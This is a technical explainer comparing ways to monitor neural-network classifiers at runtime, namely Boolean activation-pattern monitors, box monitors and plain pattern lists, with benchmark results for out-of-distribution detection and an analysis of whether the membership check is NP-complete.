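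Widening the intervals makes the monitor more tolerant, much as a larger Hamming radius does for bit patterns. The method also works with any activation function, whereas the Boolean monitor needs neurons that are clearly on or off. A monitor that covers several layers accepts an input only if the values in each of those layers lie in one of that layer's boxes.

As with the Boolean monitor, no training input that the network classified correctly can trigger a warning. Henzinger and colleagues add a stronger guarantee for boxes that have "converged", meaning that no further example of a known class would enlarge them: every warning then shows that the input doesn't belong to the predicted class. An engineer can't confirm convergence from a finite set of examples, though, and so can't know in practice whether this guarantee applies.

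### Time and memory

Henzinger and colleagues ran both monitors on the MNIST digit network from the 2018 paper, using a laptop with a four-core 2.2 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory. The box monitor's times are averages over networks trained on different numbers of digits.

| | Boolean monitor | Box monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Layers watched | 1 (40 neurons) | 4 (283 neurons) |
| Building from 60,000 images | 48 s | 8 s, plus 159 s for clustering |
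| Checking 10,000 images | 17 s | 2 s |

The box monitor watched seven times as many neurons as the Boolean monitor and still checked each image about eight times as fast, in roughly 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1.7. But it took about three and a half times as long to build, including clustering. Henzinger and colleagues compare 8 seconds for the box monitor with 48 for the Boolean one, but the 8 seconds cover only drawing the boxes, and they list the clustering time separately. In their talk, they name clustering as the current bottleneck for larger networks and suggest algorithms that process the data as it arrives.

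These figures support the practical complaint better than the theoretical one. The lookup was timed at only one layer size, so we can't tell how the time grows with the number of neurons, and the 17 seconds may be due to the software as much as the method. The box times don't closely follow the neuron count either. The traffic-sign monitor watched only 84 neurons but took about 0.73 milliseconds per image, longer than the monitors that watched hundreds.

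The memory result is more serious. Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory at 8 GB while constructing the formula for a second network's Boolean monitor, before any lookup. That network's last hidden layer has 84 neurons, well below the practical limit of around 200 BDD variables that Cheng and colleagues had given. An engineer relying on that limit would have planned for a monitor that the laptop could not build. Knowing the memory requirement in advance would prevent this.

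### Recognising classes that were not in the training data

The 2018 experiments measured whether warnings coincided with misclassified images from familiar classes. Henzinger and colleagues instead wanted to detect novelties, which are inputs from classes the network never learned. They trained each network on some of a dataset's classes and tested it on all of them. For MNIST, the number of digits used in training ranged from two to nine. The other datasets were Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and the German traffic signs.

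They compared the boxes with a simpler method that rejects a prediction when the network's confidence is below 0.9 or 0.99. This threshold performed poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes, because the network tended to assign novel images to one of those classes with high confidence. The threshold is a special case of the box monitor that watches only the output layer, requires the value for the predicted class to lie between 0.9 and 1, and leaves the other values unrestricted. Combining the threshold with the full box monitor brought no clear improvement.

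False warnings often came from boxes built from too little data. When Henzinger and colleagues added the test images of the known classes to the monitor's training data, the false warnings disappeared. This was guaranteed, because the monitor never rejects an image it has already stored, but the larger boxes also still excluded most of the same novelties, and the number detected often barely changed. With five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 also eliminated the false warnings.

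The traffic signs were harder because each class had fewer than 1,000 training images. To compensate, Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clusters (τ = 0.3) and enlarged the boxes by 10%. They could not compare the result with a Boolean monitor because the traffic-sign network had the 84-neuron layer. The CIFAR-10 results omit the Boolean monitor for the same reason.

Monitoring several layers helped most when the network had been trained on few digit classes. In those cases, a combination of layers detected more novelties than any single layer. With many classes, the last hidden layer was accurate enough alone. A 40-neuron Boolean monitor lacks the extra information that several layers provide.

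Some novelties produce values inside a box, where the monitor can't distinguish them from familiar inputs. In the November version, Henzinger and colleagues test a remedy that requires examples of novel inputs. They measure what proportion of the points in each box are novelties, then randomly reject the same proportion of future inputs that fall in that box. If 20 of 100 points in a box were novelties, the monitor would reject one in five inputs there. On Fashion-MNIST this detected more novelties but also gave more false warnings.

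### Why not a tighter shape?

A box is a crude description of a cluster. Henzinger and colleagues also tried balls and octagons. Balls, which have the same radius in every direction, were usually too coarse because neurons have different ranges. An octagon limits each neuron's value, as a box does, and also limits the sum and difference of every pair of values.

In the two-neuron example, the two neuron values for each class B training input add up to between 0.75 and 1.00. The new input (0.3, 0.7) produced 0.50 and 0.51, which add up to 1.01. An octagon around the four training vectors would therefore reject it, although the box accepts it and it lies close to the training inputs (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.7). Tighter shapes can detect more novelties, but they can also raise more false alarms.

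The additional limits make octagons slower. An octagon for d neurons needs a number of limits proportional to d², so checking a point takes quadratic time. On MNIST, octagons took 121 seconds for the second-to-last layer alone, while boxes took 2 seconds for four layers. The boxes also detected more novelties and raised fewer false warnings, though part of this advantage may come from the additional layers rather than the shape.

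### Measuring how well the boxes fit

The proportion τ determines how many boxes the monitor has and therefore how much empty space they enclose. *Outside the Box* gives little guidance on choosing τ. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) propose a way to measure its effect. They draw one large box around all the vectors of a class and divide it into a grid of equal cells. Each cluster has its own smaller box, and the clustering coverage is the fraction of cells that these smaller boxes touch.

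Their example has five points in two clusters, one with (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5), and the other with (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). A single box around all five points runs from 0.1 to 1.0 in one direction and from 0.2 to 1.0 in the other. Dividing each side into five gives 25 cells. The box around the first cluster touches four cells and the box around the second touches three, so the coverage is 7/25, meaning the two boxes accept about 28% of the space that the single box would.

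Wu and colleagues also build boxes from misclassified examples, which the earlier monitors discard. If a new input falls only in a box of correct decisions, the monitor accepts it. If it also falls in a box of incorrect decisions for the same predicted class, the monitor returns "uncertainty". The monitor rejects all other inputs. Many uncertain verdicts mean either that the boxes are too large or that the network does not separate correct from incorrect decisions at the monitored layer.

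To test this, Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for the MNIST network, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve values of τ. The inputs were 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. False alarms were rare, but most monitors missed many clothing pictures because their boxes were too large. Smaller clusters greatly reduced the misses and usually eliminated uncertain verdicts. But clusters can be too small, since a cluster with a single vector produces a box that accepts only that vector. The best τ differed between classes, and for the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9 the choice of τ made no difference.

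No single layer works best for every task either. The output layer worked best for digits, while the fourth-to-last layer was usually better for clothing. Building all 480 box monitors took 2,473 seconds on a laptop and testing them took 85, so an engineer can try many settings and replace a poor first choice in seconds.

Wu and colleagues repeat the objection to the Boolean monitor, saying that building the formula and testing membership both take a lot of computation. Their evidence is the memory failure at 84 neurons reported in *Outside the Box*. They add no measurements, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the objection.

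### From a verdict to a score

A box monitor outputs yes or no, so it treats a value just outside an interval the same as one far away. *Into the unknown* (Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) replaces this with a real number. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) also computes a score, and it brings back activation patterns, using them to construct the boxes.

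For a fully connected ReLU network, in which every neuron receives all the values from the layer before, the method first groups the training inputs by activation pattern. The clustering keeps the Hamming distance between the two most dissimilar patterns in each group as small as possible, so the members of a group differ in only a few bits. The method then draws a box around each group using the neurons' real values before ReLU. The check uses these boxes, and no step involves a Boolean formula.

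A ReLU network is a linear function of its input as long as no neuron switches on or off. A box that spans negative and positive values for n neurons can correspond to up to 2ⁿ separate pieces of the input space, one for each on/off pattern, though trained networks usually produce far fewer. Grouping similar patterns reduces the number of neurons whose range crosses zero, which reduces the empty space inside the box.

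Yahiaoui and colleagues score a new input in two ways. One score counts the values outside their intervals, and the other adds up how far outside they are. In both cases the monitor uses the box that gives the lowest score. In the three-neuron network, the patterns 101 and 011 give two groups. The box for 101 allows pre-ReLU values of 2 to 3 for neuron 1, −1 to −0.5 for neuron 2 and 2 to 3.5 for neuron 3. The input (2, 2) has the values 1, 1 and 3. The first two are outside, by 1 and 1.5, so its count is 2 and its distance is 2.5. The remote input (300, 0) also has a count of 2, but its distance is 591.5.

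A score based only on the predicted class can mislead when the network spreads its probability across several classes. Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore also average the score over all classes, weighting each class by the probability the network gives it.

Convolutional layers in image networks apply the same small filter at every position of the image, so recording each position separately would produce too many values and make the monitor sensitive to where an object appears. Yahiaoui and colleagues instead record each filter's lowest value, highest value and activation fraction, which is the share of positions where the filter is on. They cluster the images by these fractions instead of by strings of bits. Their benchmark results come from this version, so they don't directly test clustering by Hamming distance.

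The tests come from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images. "Far" images differ strongly from the training data, such as house numbers shown to a network that classifies animals and vehicles, while "near" images resemble it. The measure is the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows the weighted distance score and the best result among the other methods in Yahiaoui and colleagues' main comparison.

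| Training data | Far: boxes | Far: best other method | Near: boxes | Near: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.08% | 93.48% | 90.76% | 90.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.55% | 82.92% | 80.26% | 81.31% |
| ImageNet-200 | 95.07% | 93.98% | 84.09% | 84.84% |
| ImageNet-1K | 95.13% | 96.53% | 77.90% | 81.36% |

The boxes lead on far images in three of the four cases. On near images they are slightly ahead for CIFAR-10 and behind for the rest. They do better on near images with two transformers, a newer kind of image network, where the weighted count reaches 82.33% and 83.02%, compared with 80.09% and 78.97% for the best other methods.

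Boxes began as a monitor for small digit-recognition networks and are now competitive on networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their false-alarm rate is still far above the limit of under 1% that Chih-Hong Cheng demands for autonomous driving. With the threshold set low enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, the weighted distance score raises false alarms on 18% of familiar images in its best case (CIFAR-10 with far images) and 68% in its worst (ImageNet-1K with near images).

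The monitor still takes little time to build and run. Yahiaoui and colleagues built one for CIFAR-100 in 60 seconds. Running the network took 46 of those seconds, clustering took 14, and computing the boxes took less than 0.1. At test time, the scores added 0.8 seconds to the 4 seconds the network took to process the whole dataset.

Clustering by on/off behaviour made little difference to accuracy. Using activation fractions instead of the values in the second-to-last layer raised accuracy from 94.07% to 94.47% on far images with CIFAR-10, and lowered it from 78.82% to 77.45% on near images with CIFAR-100. The on/off information had a larger effect when it was used to build the boxes. Boxes built only from activation fractions scored 95.83% on far images with CIFAR-10, compared with 94.47% for boxes built from all the measurements, but only 72.06% on near images with CIFAR-100, compared with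 77.45%.

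## The third view: keep the bits and drop the formula

A program can also store the training patterns as a plain list of bit strings and compare each new pattern with every entry, with no formula to satisfy and no diagram to build. In *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (2022, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023), Olber, Radlak and colleagues used this approach with large networks to detect out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike the training data. Like Henzinger and colleagues, they say that the 2018 monitor can't scale to modern networks, but they give no measurements and didn't test it. Their own detector still uses binary patterns and Hamming distance. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues present the list as an extension of their own monitor that replaces the BDD with parallel hardware.

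### Searching the list

The search relies on an operation called exclusive or (XOR), which compares two bit strings and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The number of 1s in the result is the Hamming distance. In the three-neuron network, the list contains 101 and 011. The inputs (2, 2) and (0, 0) have the patterns 111 and 000:

| New pattern | XOR with 101 | XOR with 011 | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
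| 111 | 010 | 100 | 1 |
| 000 | 101 | 011 | 2 |

With a radius of 1, the monitor accepts 111 and warns about 000, just as the BDD monitor did. The two monitors always agree if they use the same patterns and radius, because a pattern is in the comfort zone exactly when its nearest recorded pattern is within that radius. But the list never has to contain the enlarged zone, so the engineer can change the radius by changing one number.

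For the MNIST monitor, each 40-bit pattern fits into one 64-bit machine word, which a processor handles in a single operation. A full scan of 60,000 patterns takes 60,000 XORs, 60,000 counts and 60,000 comparisons, whatever the input. At three billion steps per second, these 180,000 steps would take 60 microseconds, although memory delays could make it longer. Searching only the patterns of the predicted class cuts the work to about a tenth. If the engineer wants only exact matches, searching a sorted list takes at most 16 comparisons.

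A list can also handle the "don't care" bits of Cheng's robust monitor. Each entry then has a second word, called a mask, with a 0 wherever either value is acceptable. The recorded pattern 1–1 can be stored as the word 101 with the mask 101. Comparing 111 with the stored word gives 010, where the 1 marks the bit that differs. The mask clears that 1, so the monitor accepts 111.

### Memory and growth

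The 60,000 MNIST patterns take up 480 kilobytes as a list. Five boxes for each of the ten digits, at four bytes per number, take up 16 kilobytes. A BDD's memory depends on the patterns. At 16 bytes per node, it is smaller than the list only if it has fewer than 30,000 nodes.

A list of N patterns with d bits each needs N × ⌈d/64⌉ words, where the brackets mean rounding up. The table shows the effect of a larger training set and a wider layer. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images. VGG-16, one of the networks Olber and colleagues tested, has 4,096 neurons in each fully connected hidden layer.

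| Patterns | Neurons | Memory | XORs per full scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 40 | 0.48 MB | 60,000 |
| 1.2 million | 40 | 9.6 MB | 1.2 million |
| 60,000 | 4,096 | 31 MB | 3.84 million |
| 1.2 million | 4,096 | 614 MB | 76.8 million |

The largest case would take about 0.08 seconds at the speed assumed above. That may be too slow for one processor core in a vehicle, but the comparisons are independent, so a graphics processor can do many at once. Separating the patterns by class helps even more. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the predicted class has about 1,200 patterns and a scan needs about 77,000 XORs. The device still has to store all 614 megabytes.

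The resources required grow in proportion to the number of patterns and, apart from rounding, to the number of neurons. The engineer can therefore calculate them before collecting any data, as with boxes. By contrast, 4,096 neurons is about 20 times the practical limit that Cheng and colleagues gave for a BDD. But a list doesn't summarize the patterns in a fixed size. Yahiaoui and colleagues make this objection to k-nearest neighbours (KNN), a detector that stores real-valued vectors instead of bits, and it also applies to a list of patterns.

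Search structures can reduce the average work. In their conference slides, Olber and colleagues suggest a ball tree, which groups similar patterns so that a search can skip whole groups. The number of groups skipped depends on the input, so the search time is no longer fixed. They used the plain XOR scan in the paper's experiments.

### From neurons to channels

The 2018 monitor reads a small layer near the output, but most layers of an image network are convolutional. A convolutional layer has one channel per filter, and each channel contains that filter's response at every position. If a layer has 512 channels of 28 × 28 positions, a pattern with one bit per value would have 401,408 bits.

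Olber and colleagues therefore pool each channel, replacing its values with their maximum or average. The maximum worked better in their experiments. This leaves the layer with 512 values, but zero is no longer a useful threshold, because a channel's maximum is positive if its filter responds anywhere in the image. Instead, they set the smallest p per cent of the values to 0 and the remaining positive values to 1.

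Suppose five channels have the maxima 0.1, 2.0, 0.4, 3.5 and 0.9. A threshold of zero gives 11111. With p = 60, the three smallest values become 0 and the pattern is 01010. A 1 in such a pattern means the channel is among the strongest for this image, which is different from a ReLU neuron being on.

For each layer, the detector finds the nearest training pattern of the predicted class. It then combines the results from several layers, either by majority vote or by adding up how far each distance lies above or below that layer's threshold. A grid search chooses the layers, the percentiles and the type of pooling. This search needs out-of-distribution images, which neither the BDD monitor nor the basic box monitor requires.

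Tuning these settings for one kind of unfamiliar image may make the detector worse for another. In their 2023 supplementary material, Olber and colleagues examine one layer of a network trained on Fashion-MNIST. With p = 30, the detector separated clothing from MNIST digits with 83% accuracy and from random noise with 67%. With p = 90, accuracy fell to 64% for digits and rose to 79% for noise.

The supplement also explains why bits might carry enough information. Training changes a weight w according to the gradient ∂E/∂w, which measures how the error E responds to a small change in that weight. For a weight that connects an earlier neuron with value o to a ReLU neuron with sum z and output a, the gradient is

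∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂a × R′(z) × o

where R′(z), the slope of ReLU, is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. An example can therefore change a neuron's incoming weights only if the neuron is on for that example. This is a reason to record which neurons are on. It doesn't show that the size of their values is irrelevant, because the gradient also contains the value o.

### Results in 2023 and since

Olber and colleagues tested the detector on two image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with seven datasets ranging from handwritten digits to small colour photographs. Each test used one dataset to train the network, a second to tune the detector's settings, and a third to supply the unfamiliar images. This is stricter than tuning and testing on the same kind of unfamiliar image. They averaged the results over 308 combinations.

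The table compares the pattern list with the two strongest competitors overall. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the neuron values lie from a class average, accounting for how the neurons vary together. ODIN rescales the network's confidence and slightly alters the image to make familiar inputs stand out. The table uses the same measure as the OpenOOD tests, where guessing scores 50%.

| Network and training data | Pattern list | Mahalanobis | ODIN |
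|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, average | 91.37% | 88.36% | 86.50% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 83.59% | 88.72% | 91.52% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 92.89% | 84.34% | 74.94% |
| ResNet-50, average | 85.67% | 84.59% | 85.61% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 83.55% | 84.85% | 92.31% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 83.28% | 81.75% | 83.16% |

The list has the best average on both networks, but on ResNet-50 it beats ODIN by only 0.06 percentage points. It does clearly worse than ODIN on CIFAR-10.

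The comparison also gives the list an advantage, because Olber and colleagues tried 16 configurations per network and entered the best ones, while the other methods used the settings from their original papers. Only two of the 16 configurations were more accurate than the Mahalanobis method on VGG-16, and seven were on ResNet-50. The results show that bits can compete with real values, but the exact ranking is less certain.

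The detector was fast enough for many uses. On a 2017 graphics card, it took an average of 8 milliseconds per image with VGG-16 and 15 with ResNet-50, including the time to run the network itself. A simple confidence threshold took 2 and 7 milliseconds, so using the patterns added roughly 6 to 8 milliseconds.

The list's current rank is unclear, because the main comparison by Yahiaoui and colleagues in 2026 leaves it out. Its lead over the Mahalanobis method does little to settle this, since that method scores only 69.39% on far images with CIFAR-100 in their comparison, while KNN reaches 82.40%. The abbreviation "NAP", which Olber and colleagues use for their detector, can also mislead, because *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) uses it for an unrelated method from 2022 that also pools channels but keeps their real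 values.

### What the list gives up

With a list, questions about one pattern are easy to answer. Questions about the whole comfort zone can be much harder, though some are still manageable. For example, two zones of radius γ overlap exactly when a recorded pattern of one class is within 2γ of a recorded pattern of the other. For two digits with 6,000 patterns each, checking this takes 36 million XORs.

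Counting the patterns in a zone is harder, because the neighbourhoods of different recorded patterns overlap. At radius 5, each 40-bit pattern has a neighbourhood of 760,099 patterns, so a program working from the list might have to check 4.6 billion patterns for duplicates. A BDD gives the count in one pass over its nodes. It can also represent all patterns outside the zone, which Cheng, Wu and colleagues needed in 2022 to find untested corners. For 40 neurons, listing those patterns would take about 1.1 trillion entries.

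This also affects safety proofs. Cheng and colleagues explain in their tutorial how a box monitor can support one. A verification program assumes that the neuron values at the monitored layer lie inside the box, then tries to prove that the remaining layers can't produce an unsafe output. The monitor checks the assumption at runtime. Replacing the box with a list of bit patterns could give the verifier 60,000 separate cases, because a list doesn't merge patterns that share bits. Bits are also a weak assumption for such a proof, whether they are stored in a list or a BDD, because they set no upper limit on the value of a neuron that is on.

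### What one bit per neuron gives up

Neuron values of 0.01 and 10 both get a 1, while 0.01 and −0.01 get different bits, so the pattern is a poor measure of how much two values differ.

Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, describe what the pattern does preserve. If two inputs turn on the same neurons in every hidden layer, the network applies the same affine function to both, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. In the three-neuron network, take the class score from the earlier example, 2n₁ + 0.1n₂ + 1.5n₃. For every input with the pattern 101, neuron 2 contributes nothing and the score is

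2(u − 1) + 1.5(u + v − 1) = 3.5u + 1.5v − 3.5

The training input (3, 0) scores 7 and the distant input (300, 0) scores 1,046.5. The pattern determines the function but not where the input lies within the region with that pattern.

Hamming distance may not follow distance between inputs either. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes |x| − 1, which a network can build from two ReLU neurons in the layer before. The neuron is on at x = −2 and x = 2 but off at x = 0, so its bit for −2 matches the bit for 2 but not the bit for 0, which is closer. *The Space Between* (2025) shows that this can happen to whole regions of the input space. A small Hamming distance therefore doesn't prove that an input is close to the training data, though this isn't necessarily a fault in the monitor, since treating the two inputs alike may suit the network's task.

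Liu, Tian and colleagues argue in *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) that reducing neurons to on or off discards useful detail about how their values are distributed. Their detector multiplies each neuron's value by a gradient that reflects the neuron's influence on the output and the network's confidence. It then scales the result to between 0 and 1 and assigns it to one of, for example, 50 intervals. Before deployment, a program counts how many training examples fall into each interval. If an interval contains O examples and O* is the number required for full coverage, a new value in that interval scores min(O/O*, 1). With O* = 50, an interval with 20 examples gives 0.4, an empty one gives 0 and one with 300 gives 1. The detector averages these scores over the neurons in each layer, adds the layer averages and issues a warning if the total is low.

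On far images, coverage scored 94.60% with CIFAR-10 and 86.98% with CIFAR-100, compared with 93.48% and 82.92% for the best of 21 other methods, which did not include the pattern list. Coverage needs only a fixed set of counts per neuron, and 1,000 training images were enough to build it for CIFAR-10. But it scores each neuron separately, so it can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values, as a list of patterns can.

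Keeping real values explains only part of this success. In a single-layer test on ImageNet, the neuron values alone scored 89.42%, and adding the gradient raised this to 94.57%. Finer intervals didn't always help. With one layer on CIFAR-10, the score was 91.80% with ten intervals, 93.21% with 50 and 89.69% with 1,000. Liu and colleagues didn't test two intervals, which would be the closest equivalent to one bit. The small loss from 50 to ten suggests a few bits per neuron may be enough.

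Another detector, activation shaping, allows a more direct comparison between bits and values. It removes the weakest values in a layer and passes the rest through the remaining layers. One version, ASH-P, leaves the remaining values unchanged, while ASH-B replaces them all with a single constant, which keeps only the on/off information. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and shown images from CIFAR-100, ASH-P scored 85.75% and ASH-B 74.11%. A pattern list may lose less than ASH-B does, because it leaves the network unchanged, while ASH-B feeds altered values back into a network that was not trained on them.

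The loss probably matters most for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. Yahiaoui and colleagues built some boxes from activation fractions alone and others from the real values of the second-to-last layer. The activation-fraction boxes scored 7.56 percentage points lower on near images with CIFAR-100, but 3.31 points higher on far images with CIFAR-10. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping one bit per neuron, because an activation fraction carries more information than a single bit and the two versions read different layers. A cleaner test would run KNN and a pattern list on the same layer of the same network.

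## Is the membership check NP-complete?

If the patterns are stored as a list, the lookup is plain string comparison, but the 2019 objection by Henzinger and colleagues is about patterns stored as a Boolean function. They inferred from a reduction to satisfiability that the monitor can't scale beyond a few neurons. The reduction is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion, because easy problems can also be reduced to satisfiability. The lookup is in P. Some related questions are NP-complete, including one about Hamming distance and several about the network itself.

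### The lookup as a satisfiability problem

The inputs to the membership problem are a Boolean function f of d variables, given as a formula or a diagram, and a string b of d bits. The answer is yes if f(b) = 1. This matches the formal definition of the monitor in the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues.

To turn this into a satisfiability problem, add one short clause per neuron that fixes the neuron's variable to the observed bit. The clause for neuron i, written cᵢ, is pᵢ if the neuron is on and ¬pᵢ if it is off. The new formula is

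F = f ∧ c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ c_d

Only the assignment b satisfies the last d clauses, so F is satisfiable exactly when f(b) = 1. In the three-neuron network, the stored set was {101, 011} and the input (2, 2) had the pattern 111. If we write f as an "and" of "ors", the formula becomes

F = (p₁ ∨ p₂) ∧ (¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂) ∧ p₃ ∧ p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₃

The added clauses p₁ and p₂ contradict ¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂, so F is unsatisfiable and the monitor warns.

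Writing F takes one pass over f and b, so this is a polynomial-time reduction from membership to satisfiability. Membership is therefore at most as hard as satisfiability. This upper bound is very loose, since a problem as easy as checking whether a number is even also reduces to satisfiability.

A proof of hardness would have to start from an arbitrary formula ψ and produce, in polynomial time, a stored function f and a pattern b such that f(b) = 1 exactly when ψ is satisfiable. Setting f = ψ doesn't work, because b then has to be a satisfying assignment of ψ, and finding one is the original problem. Converting ψ into a BDD first would make satisfiability easy to check, but the conversion can take exponential time, and a reduction must run in polynomial time.

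No polynomial-time reduction from satisfiability to the membership check can exist unless P = NP. Evaluating f at b takes polynomial time, so such a reduction followed by one evaluation would decide satisfiability in polynomial time. The check is therefore NP-complete only if P = NP, and in that case NP-completeness would not imply that the check is hard, because every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

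### What one lookup costs

If the monitor is a Boolean formula, the membership check evaluates it once, in time linear in the formula's length. The formula can be far longer than the pattern being checked. If it lists N complete patterns over d neurons, joined by "or", evaluating it reads at most N × d variables, which is 2.4 million for all 60,000 MNIST training images and 40 neurons.

A BDD removes the dependence on N. No path tests a variable twice, so a lookup in a 40-neuron layer takes at most 40 tests, however many nodes the diagram has. This count treats following an arrow as one step. A stricter count includes the bits in each node's memory address, but a diagram for d variables has at most 2^d + 1 nodes, so an address needs at most d + 1 bits. For 40 neurons, the lookup reads at most 40 × 41 = 1,640 address bits. Cheng and colleagues' linear bound is therefore right if following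 an arrow counts as one step, and lookup time is still polynomial if the address bits are counted.

Henzinger and colleagues also called the monitor's running time data-dependent. For a BDD lookup, this is true in a limited sense. In the small diagram, the pattern 111 needed two tests and 101 needed three, but no lookup needs more than d tests. The diagram's memory use does depend on the data, but that is a separate problem.

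Software that literally carried out the reduction would not take exponential time either. Suppose a program builds the BDD of F by joining the stored BDD with the clauses for the observed bits. At each node, one of the two branches contradicts an observed bit and immediately becomes 0, so the program continues down the other. It therefore follows the same path as an ordinary lookup.

Suppose instead that the program passes F, written as an "and" of "ors", to a SAT solver. These solvers use a rule called unit propagation. When only one variable can still make a clause true, the solver gives it the value that does so and simplifies the other clauses. The added clauses each contain one variable, so unit propagation fixes all d variables and the solver never has to search by guessing values. In the example, it sets p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 1, finds that ¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂ is false, and stops. A general-purpose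 solver may still add overhead to each lookup.

### Formulas with auxiliary variables

The argument so far assumes that every variable in the stored formula φ belongs to a neuron. A formula may also contain auxiliary variables, which have no observed value. The monitor then accepts b if some setting y of the auxiliary variables makes φ(b, y) true.

This version of membership is NP-complete. It is in NP because the setting y is a certificate that one can check by evaluating φ. It is NP-hard because satisfiability reduces to it. Given any formula ψ whose variables are all auxiliary, let φ(b, y) = ψ(y), so that φ ignores the neurons. The monitor then accepts every pattern if ψ is satisfiable and none if it isn't. The 2019 objection would therefore be sound for a monitor that stored arbitrary formulas of this kind.

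In practice, most auxiliary variables don't make the membership check hard, because the neurons determine their values. Engineers introduce them to rewrite a formula as an "and" of "ors" without making it much longer. For the two stored patterns, let t₁ stand for p₁ ∧ ¬p₂ ∧ p₃ and t₂ for ¬p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₃. The rewritten formula contains clauses that define t₁ and t₂, plus the clause t₁ ∨ t₂. For the pattern 111, ¬t₁ ∨ ¬p₂ forces t₁ to 0 and ¬t₂ ∨ ¬p₁ forces t₂ to 0. This makes t₁ ∨ t₂ false, so unit propagation again finds the answer without guessing.

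The 2018 monitor enlarges its comfort zone with existential quantification, the operation "for some value of pⱼ". The BDD software carries out each quantification while building the diagram, so the finished diagram tests only neurons. If an engineer instead stored the original patterns and left the quantifiers in place, the formula would be "some recorded pattern q differs from the observed pattern in at most r positions", and every lookup would include a search for q.

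### Searching for a nearby pattern

The difficulty of the membership check depends on how the engineer stored the patterns. The inputs are a stored set of patterns, an observed pattern b and a radius r. The answer is yes if some pattern in the set is within Hamming distance r of b.

With a plain list, the program compares b with each of the N patterns, which takes at most N × d bit comparisons for any radius. A formula that joins partial patterns with "or" is just as easy to check, because the program can ignore the "don't care" bits. For the partial pattern 1–1 and the observed pattern 000, the first and third bits disagree, so the distance is 2. The program repeats this for each partial pattern and keeps the smallest distance.

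For a BDD, the search is a shortest-path problem. Following an arrow costs 0 if it agrees with the observed bit and 1 if it doesn't. A variable that a path skips costs nothing, because its value can match b. The distance from b to the stored set is the cost of the cheapest path from the root to the end point 1. A program can find it by starting at the end points, with cost 0 for the end point 1 and infinite cost for the end point 0, and working back to the root. For a node that tests pᵢ,

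cost = min(cost of the node reached by following bᵢ, 1 + cost of the other node)

Take the diagram for {101, 011} and the pattern 111. Its root tests p₁ and leads to L if p₁ is 1 and to R if p₁ is 0. Both test p₂, and a node that L and R share tests p₃. The calculation goes as follows:

| Node | Cost if the path agrees with 111 | Cost if it disagrees | Smaller cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared node (p₃) | 0 | infinite | 0 |
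| L (p₂) | infinite | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| R (p₂) | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| Root (p₁) | 1, through L | 1 + 0, through R | 1 |

The distance is 1, as in the list. The calculation visits every node once, so its time is linear in the size of the diagram rather than the number of neurons. The 2018 monitor avoids this calculation at runtime by adding the neighbouring patterns beforehand, so each lookup follows a single path. But an engineer who uses the shortest-path calculation can change the radius without rebuilding the diagram.

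The problem becomes NP-complete when the set is stored as an arbitrary "and" of "ors" (conjunctive normal form, or CNF) and the radius can be as large as d. It is in NP because an accepted pattern within distance r of b is a certificate, which we can check by evaluating the formula on it and counting the bits that differ from b. To prove hardness, we must reduce from a problem already known to be NP-hard, and we use CNF satisfiability. Given any CNF formula ψ with n variables, we store ψ itself, set b to n zeros and let r = n. Every assignment is within distance n of b, so the answer is yes exactly when ψ is satisfiable.

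When r = n, the radius excludes nothing, so all the difficulty comes from satisfiability. For smaller r, the distance can make the check hard even when satisfiability is trivial. The vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete, is to decide whether, in a set of points joined by lines, k points can be chosen so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. To write this as a formula, each point gets a variable, which is 1 if the point is chosen, and each line gets a clause such as p₁ ∨ p₂. Setting every variable to 1 satisfies the formula. But the distance from 00…0 to a satisfying assignment is the number of chosen points, so deciding whether there is one within distance k is NP-complete. For a triangle, the formula is (p₁ ∨ p₂) ∧ (p₂ ∨ p₃) ∧ (p₁ ∨ p₃). The nearest satisfying assignments to 000 have two 1s, so the answer is no for r = 1 and yes for r = 2.

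*Minimal Distance of Propositional Models* (Behrisch, Hermann and colleagues, 2015) determines when the distance problem is in P and when it is NP-complete, for formulas that join constraints of fixed types with "and". The problem is in P if every constraint fixes a variable or makes two variables equal or opposite, and also if every constraint fixes a variable or makes one variable imply another. For every other collection of constraint types it is NP-complete. The hard cases include systems of parity equations, which require an even or odd number of certain variables to be 1. Satisfiability is easy for such systems, but finding the nearest solution is the problem of decoding a message from a noisy channel.

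Behrisch and colleagues also show that auxiliary variables don't move the boundary between easy and hard cases of the distance problem, even though they can make an easy membership check NP-complete. The proof replaces each ordinary variable with many copies, so that the auxiliary variables contribute almost nothing to the distance.

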